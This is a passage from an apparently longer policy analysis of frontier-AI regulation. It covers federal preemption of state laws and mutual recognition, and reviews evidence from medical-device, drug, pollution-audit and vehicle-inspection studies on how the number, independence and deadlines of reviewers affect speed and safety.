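| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |

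None of these has overridden the frontier laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, in the view of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), neither the president nor the trade commission can preempt state law alone. Phillips-Robins and Singer think Congress is the most likely route to preemption. But Colorado's retreat shows that pressure can weaken state law without a ruling. According to EPIC, the state's new law drops many of the safety and testing requirements in the old one.

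The FRONTIER Act matters most here because it targets the same companies as SB 53 and RAISE. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Transparency and incident reporting are the core of all three state laws, but only Illinois requires outside evaluation. States could still protect children and regulate the companies that deploy AI.

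In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would limit the override to state laws less protective than the federal one. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, so her version has better prospects from January.

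A floor would give developers less relief than they want, because one strict state's rules could still determine how they release a model nationwide. Someone would also have to decide which law is "more protective". Illinois requires an outside evaluation and New York requires faster incident reports, and neither law is obviously stricter overall. Alan Butler of EPIC suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would leave the states less reason to add their own. Fiefia, who told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI," objects to a freeze because the technology would change while the states waited.

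Under mutual recognition, the authorities would stay separate, but one could accept work a company had already done for another. RAISE takes a step in this direction by allowing New York to declare a federal standard equivalent to its own, so that a company meeting the federal rule also meets the state's. The idea comes from SB 53. New York can make little use of this power until a suitable federal standard exists, though Phillips-Robins and Singer note that even non-binding federal guidance could serve as one.

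Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "single set of global principles and standards" in September, and Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". A narrower agreement might be easier to reach and would fit the evidence better. Authorities that only read a developer's documents could accept one common report and lose very little. Those that test models themselves have more reason to keep their own tests, because a government that relies on another's results will also miss any problems the other tester missed.

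## Studies that compare review structures: devices, drugs and paid inspectors

No study seems to have randomly assigned similar products to one regulator or to several and then counted the delays and failures. Most studies compare whole jurisdictions, which also differ in how strict their laws are and who pays the reviewers. Studies of drug deadlines and hired inspectors come closer to isolating a single cause, but they cover products quite unlike AI.

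### AI devices sold in both Europe and the United States

*Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger, 2021) offers the most direct comparison for AI. It found 222 AI devices that entered the United States market and 240 that entered the European market between January 2015 and March 2020. Of the 124 that reached both, 80 came to Europe first. In the United States, 116 of the 124 went through the 510(k) pathway, and these received their European CE mark a median of 137 days before their American clearance. Adjusting for medical specialty, company size and similar factors raised the gap to 166 days.

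Europe's many reviewers may have had little to do with this lead. Under the old directives, 85 of the 240 European devices were in class I, so their manufacturers certified them without a notified body. For these devices, about a third of the total, the comparison is between FDA review and no outside review. If a company certified its own device on the day it applied to the FDA, its lead in Europe would equal the full length of the FDA's review. That review took a median of 151 days for the AI devices cleared in 2024, so self-certification alone could produce a gap of about the size observed for the devices it covered.

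The dates also depend on where each company applied first, which the researchers couldn't observe. The gap leaves out 214 devices that they found in only one market. They may have missed others, because Europe had no public register and they had to piece their list together from national databases, company websites and news articles.

Muehlematter and colleagues think less rigorous European evaluation may explain the lead, though they want more analysis before drawing conclusions. They also raise the possibility of forum shopping, because devices from English companies were in class I more often than chance would predict. But class I devices didn't need a notified body, so this pattern can't show that companies picked lenient ones. It might show that English companies read the classification rules generously.

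The study counts each product once, at its first approval, so it can't show which market had the better version of a software product at any given time. A hospital in Munich might have had a stroke detector five months before one in Boston, but if the American clearance came with a change control plan, the Boston hospital could get the next three versions earlier.

### Why implants reached Europe years earlier

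Europe's lead was much longer for medical devices in general. *Pre-marketing authorization of new medical devices in the European Union* (2015) compared dates for 201 new devices and found that 85% came to Europe first. The median lead across all 201 was 2.4 years, and the gap grew by about two and a half months a year over the study period.

Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, report an even longer lag of three to seven years. That range rests on just seven devices, because only seven of the 27 European products they examined had also reached the American market. (One of the gaps in their table, five years for a drug-coated balloon, seems to start from a rival product's European approval. The balloon's own gap was three years, which doesn't change the range.)

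The lag between European and American approval depends heavily on which American route a device takes. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) studied heart, bone and nerve devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010 in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*. For devices approved in both markets, the median lag was one month if the device went through 510(k) and 36.3 months if it needed a new premarket approval, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, so a lag of several years for heart valves is a poor guide to the lag for AI devices.

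Even for premarket approval, the FDA's own review can't account for most of the three years. In 2009, near the end of a long period of worsening review times, the FDA took an average of 427 days, or about 14 months, to decide such applications. Much of the remaining time probably went into clinical trials that American law required and European law did not, or passed before a company decided that the American market was worth the expense.

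A European approval also did not mean that patients could get the device. According to RAPS, Saptarshi Basu and John Hassenplug, who worked for the FDA, argued that European reimbursement decisions in effect extended the review. As FDA employees, they had a reason to prefer counting review time this way, but the Austrian data partly support them. In the cases that Wild and colleagues studied, applications for hospital coverage came one to three years after the CE mark.

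Early access also had drawbacks. A device that treats high blood pressure by destroying nerves near the kidneys received its CE mark in 2008, so European doctors had been able to use it for six years when it failed to show a sufficient benefit in an American trial with 535 patients in 2014. In 2009 the FDA refused a heart implant that had been on the European market since 2005. Cases like these don't show how often early European access helped patients, because a study of coverage decisions can't be used to count the people who benefited from getting a good device three years sooner.

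Wild and colleagues couldn't see the evidence that notified bodies had used, so they substituted the studies available at the Austrian assessment. These were usually a few small trials or reports on series of patients, whereas the FDA typically had a large randomised trial. Since the assessments came after the CE mark, this substitution probably makes the European evidence look better than it was. The difference in evidence is therefore fairly convincing, but it comes from the legal standard. A single European agency with the same lax standard could have approved the same devices.

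### Recalls of devices that launched first in Europe

If Europe approved devices on less evidence, more of them should have gone wrong. Hwang and colleagues searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016 among their 309 devices:

| Where the device was approved first | Devices | With a safety alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

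Devices that launched first in Europe had a hazard ratio of 2.9 (95% interval 1.4 to 6.2) after adjustment for device type, company size, regulatory route and other factors.

The first row combines 129 devices that later reached the United States with 103 that had not. TCTMD mistakenly describes all 232 as unapproved there. Some of the 103 may have stayed out because problems in Europe ended the American application, in which case their failures would have put them in the European group. The researchers' model has a separate term for devices approved only in Europe, so this can't easily explain the whole result.

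Companies' choices about where to launch are a bigger difficulty. A manufacturer had good reason to launch a risky new implant first in Europe, where it needed less evidence, and a modest variation on an old product first in the United States. The adjustments reduce this problem but can't remove it, because a company knows more about its device's risks than a researcher can code from public documents. The ratio of 2.9 therefore reflects both weaker screening and the kind of product it attracted. From a regulator's point of view, both are consequences of having the easier rules. But the figure has limited value for judging whether fifty reviewers do worse than one, because Europe and the United States also applied different laws.

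Recall counts also depend heavily on reporting. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review from 2012, reports that in Britain manufacturers' own safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. It is very unlikely that devices became twelve times as dangerous in four years. The review found only one earlier study that directly compared European and American recalls, by a consulting firm that the American industry association AdvaMed had paid.

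The comparison would be even harder for AI software, because a regime that let companies fix faults through unrecorded updates would appear safer no matter how many faults its reviewers had let through.

### What additional testing was worth for stents

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) measured the effect of stricter testing within Europe, using monthly hospital data from 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, the small tubes that hold narrowed heart arteries open. On average, European doctors could choose among 39 stents and American doctors among 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier.

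Only some of the stents on sale in Europe were going through American trials at the same time. If the trials produced useful information, European doctors should have changed how they used these stents as results came in, and they did. Their use of the tested stents grew and became steadier, while their use of the other stents showed neither pattern. The comparison assumes that companies chose stents for American trials because they expected them to sell well, not because their quality was more uncertain. The early data fit this assumption.

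Europe thus benefited from American testing. Grennan and Town estimate that the welfare of European patients and hospitals would have fallen by 6.4% if American testing had been as light as Europe's. A strict territory produces evidence that others can use, which is an argument for territorial review that the Sah–Stiglitz model leaves out. The argument holds only if the strict territory publishes what it learns, which the American government doesn't do with its classified tests of frontier models.

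The two economists also estimate that Europe would have done best with trials at least 16 to 17 months longer, and that American policy was about right. These estimates come from a model of one market with a well-established product. In a post for LSE, they say Europe's newer clinical requirements are a step in the right direction for stents, but urge caution about applying the result elsewhere.

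Their most interesting result for AI is that European hospitals learned practically nothing about stents by using them, probably because nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient. If such learning had been as informative as a trial and had cost nothing, welfare could have been 15% to 18% higher. AI may come closer to that ideal, because the use of software is far easier to record than the use of a stent. But after a hospital has spent a year learning how well a program works, the next update may make much of that knowledge obsolete.

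### Has the order of launch reversed?

All of these studies describe European law before May 2021, when the Medical Device Regulation ended self-certification for most diagnostic software. A European certificate now usually takes much longer to get than a 510(k) clearance.

*The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) found 27 AI devices for intensive care on the American market and 15 on the European market in mid-2025, with six on both. After one early product, American authorisations resumed in 2018 and European ones only in 2021.

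The dates don't fit the idea that Europe's stricter law caused this apparent reversal. If strict certification had been the obstacle, Europe should have authorised more products before the law changed than after. But the FDA authorised six of the products in the American count between 2018 and 2020, while Europe still had its easier law, and the EU matched the American number of authorisations in 2022 and 2023. The study's sample may explain this pattern, because it includes only products still on sale and would miss European devices that left the market when the stricter law arrived.

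The European count is also less complete. For the United States, Freyer and colleagues searched the FDA's list of AI devices, but for Europe they had to rely largely on cross-checks, published studies and a Google search. The two counts cover slightly different products, since some software that advises doctors needs no approval in the United States, and both of the purely administrative products in the study were European. The totals also don't show which market got the same product first. The study gives dates in both markets for only one shared product, a patient-monitoring program called Visensia, which reached the United States in 2008 and Europe in 2010, against the trend at the time.

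The figures, the longer certification times and the industry survey in which fewer companies chose Europe for a first launch together make it likely that Europe has lost its lead. Repeating the 2021 study with devices launched since then would give much better evidence. If the order has reversed, the change in the strictness of the law is probably the cause, because the review structures stayed the same, with a single agency in the United States and competing bodies in Europe.

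### Drugs: three agencies, recognition and shared review

Drug review is a useful check on this conclusion because the FDA reviews both drugs and devices. Van Norman (2016) explains in *Drugs and Devices* that the United States has always relied on one central agency, while Europe had to coordinate national systems. For many new drugs, the EU now also has a central route, in which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the drug and the Commission authorises it for every member state.

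*Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2012) compared the drugs that the FDA, the EMA and Health Canada approved between 2001 and 2010. The median first review took 303 days at the FDA, 366 at the EMA and 352 at Health Canada. Of the 190 drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 64% were approved first in the United States.

In roughly the same decade, Europe usually had new devices first and the United States usually had new drugs first. The FDA reviewed both, so having a single reviewer can't by itself explain why the United States came second for devices. Europe sent drugs through a demanding central review and devices through lightly regulated private bodies. Because the number of reviewers and their strictness changed together, this comparison can't separate their effects. Downing and colleagues also studied only approved drugs, and companies often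 apply first in the United States because drug prices are higher there.

The EU's other main route for drugs resembles the one Tesla used, except that it has a deadline and arbitration. One country approves the drug, and the others have 90 days to recognise the decision. A country that sees a serious risk to public health can object, and if the countries can't agree, the EMA's scientific committee reviews the dispute and the Commission makes a binding decision.

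The central route for drugs is hard to compare with recognition on speed or care, because the law sends certain kinds of drug, including most new cancer treatments, through the central route. There is better evidence about incentives. In *Regulating Medicines in Europe*, Abraham and Lewis (2000) used interviews with regulators and companies to describe how national agencies competed for applications and their fees, partly by being quick. These agencies were public bodies, so public ownership doesn't necessarily prevent the pressure that people usually associate with notified bodies. The interviews don't show that the faster agencies approved worse drugs.

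Since 2019 the FDA has tried to save time through Project Orbis, in which it invites regulators in countries such as Australia, Canada and Switzerland to review some cancer drugs at the same time as it does. The agencies discuss the application, but each decides for its own territory. The paper *Project Orbis* (de Claro and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the first year companies filed with the partner agencies a median of 0.6 months after filing with the FDA. Median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at the partners.

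Much of the benefit probably comes from companies filing in different countries at nearly the same time, since a patient in Canada otherwise waits for the company to apply there and then for the regulator to decide. But the project had no comparison group, and it took promising cancer drugs that regulators wanted to approve quickly anyway. Discussion among reviewers may also make their errors more alike, which would reduce the value of having several reviewers.

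This arrangement would suit frontier AI fairly well, because developers usually release the same system everywhere at once, and the British and American institutes worked in a similar way when they tested OpenAI's o1. Updates would be difficult, because five agencies that meet for one drug every few years could not easily do the same for an AI model that changes every six weeks.

### What happens just before a deadline

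In 1992 the US Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for accepting review deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals then bunched up in the last two months before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, the odds that a company later withdrew a drug approved in those two months for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and the odds that the drug later received the FDA's most serious warning label were 4.4 times as high.

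Both estimates are very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn. The 95% interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study contained data errors and that they could not confirm the result with the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues stood by their main conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis that again linked approvals near the deadline to later safety problems.

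A rush to decide before the deadline explains the pattern better than the difficulty of the drugs does. Difficult drugs might take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, but the comparison group includes drugs whose review ran past the deadline, and these should have been the most difficult of all. The reviewers' workload and pressure from patients may also have played a part.

This is the best available evidence on deadlines specifically, because the agency and the legal standard stayed the same and only the timing of the decision differed. It matters for devices too, because 510(k) decisions in at least one FDA office also cluster just before the 90-day target, and Europe's notified bodies will soon have time limits. A cluster of decisions just before a deadline isn't harmful in itself, but it would be easy to check whether devices cleared on day 89 have more recalls than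 those cleared on day 60.

Mistakes from a rushed approval are easier to fix in software than in drugs, because the company can send out a corrected version overnight. But they can also do more damage before anyone notices, since a new version may reach every user on the same day.

### When the regulator chooses and pays the inspector

European manufacturers choose and pay their notified body. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which one notified body described itself as "working on behalf of the manufacturer" and treated the clinical data as commercially sensitive. It is hard to tell from European records whether being chosen and paid by the manufacturer makes a reviewer lenient, but in an experiment in India, researchers changed this kind of arrangement and measured the result.

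The state of Gujarat required polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported them to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the existing system, in which factories chose their own auditors. In the other, each factory was assigned an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Other inspectors repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

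Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the true share was 59% according to independent measurements. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by polluting less, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

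The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than any of the comparisons between Europe and the United States. The same kind of private inspector can be almost useless under one arrangement and fairly honest under another. The study can't show how much of the change came from taking the choice of inspector away from the factory, because the new system also brought repeat measurements and, later, bonuses. A government that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement.

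The distinction between choosing a reviewer and paying one matters in medical regulation. American manufacturers also pay fees to the FDA, but they can't pay another agency instead if they dislike its decision. The auditors that AI companies will hire under the White House accord are more like those in Gujarat before the experiment, although concern for their reputations may restrain AI companies more than it would an unknown factory.

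Repeat measurements would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to apply to AI. A developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first auditor tested, and a second auditor can run the same tests on it, whereas a factory's smoke has blown away by the time a second inspector arrives. Repeating the tests catches a false report about that copy but doesn't show that customers are using the same version, so the second auditor would also need access to the live product. Another difference is that the law sets a numerical limit on factory emissions, while two honest auditors can disagree about whether an AI model is acceptably safe.

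### Competition among vehicle testers

Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied inspectors who compete for customers. They used about 28 million emissions tests from private garages in New York State, where car owners chose the garage and the state set the price. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Owners whose cars failed were less likely to come back, so a strict garage lost business.

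This study comes closest to testing what happens as the number of alternative reviewers grows. The legal standard was the same everywhere and garages could not compete on price, so leniency was one of the few things they could offer customers. But competitors were not assigned at random, so areas with many garages may have had different cars from areas with few. The researchers could reduce that problem by comparing garages in many ways, but they could not retest the 28 million cars to check the results.

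The effect is likely to be weaker for notified bodies in some respects. A driver whose car fails can drive to another garage within minutes, while a device maker that changes its notified body may lose a year and has to disclose any earlier refusal. Notified bodies can also compete on price and speed. But losing one large manufacturer matters far more to a notified body than losing one driver does to a garage.

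Software increases that dependence. Car owners return for a test once a year, but a company that needs a review for each significant update may return every few months, so a reviewer that refuses one version risks losing the fees for all the later ones.
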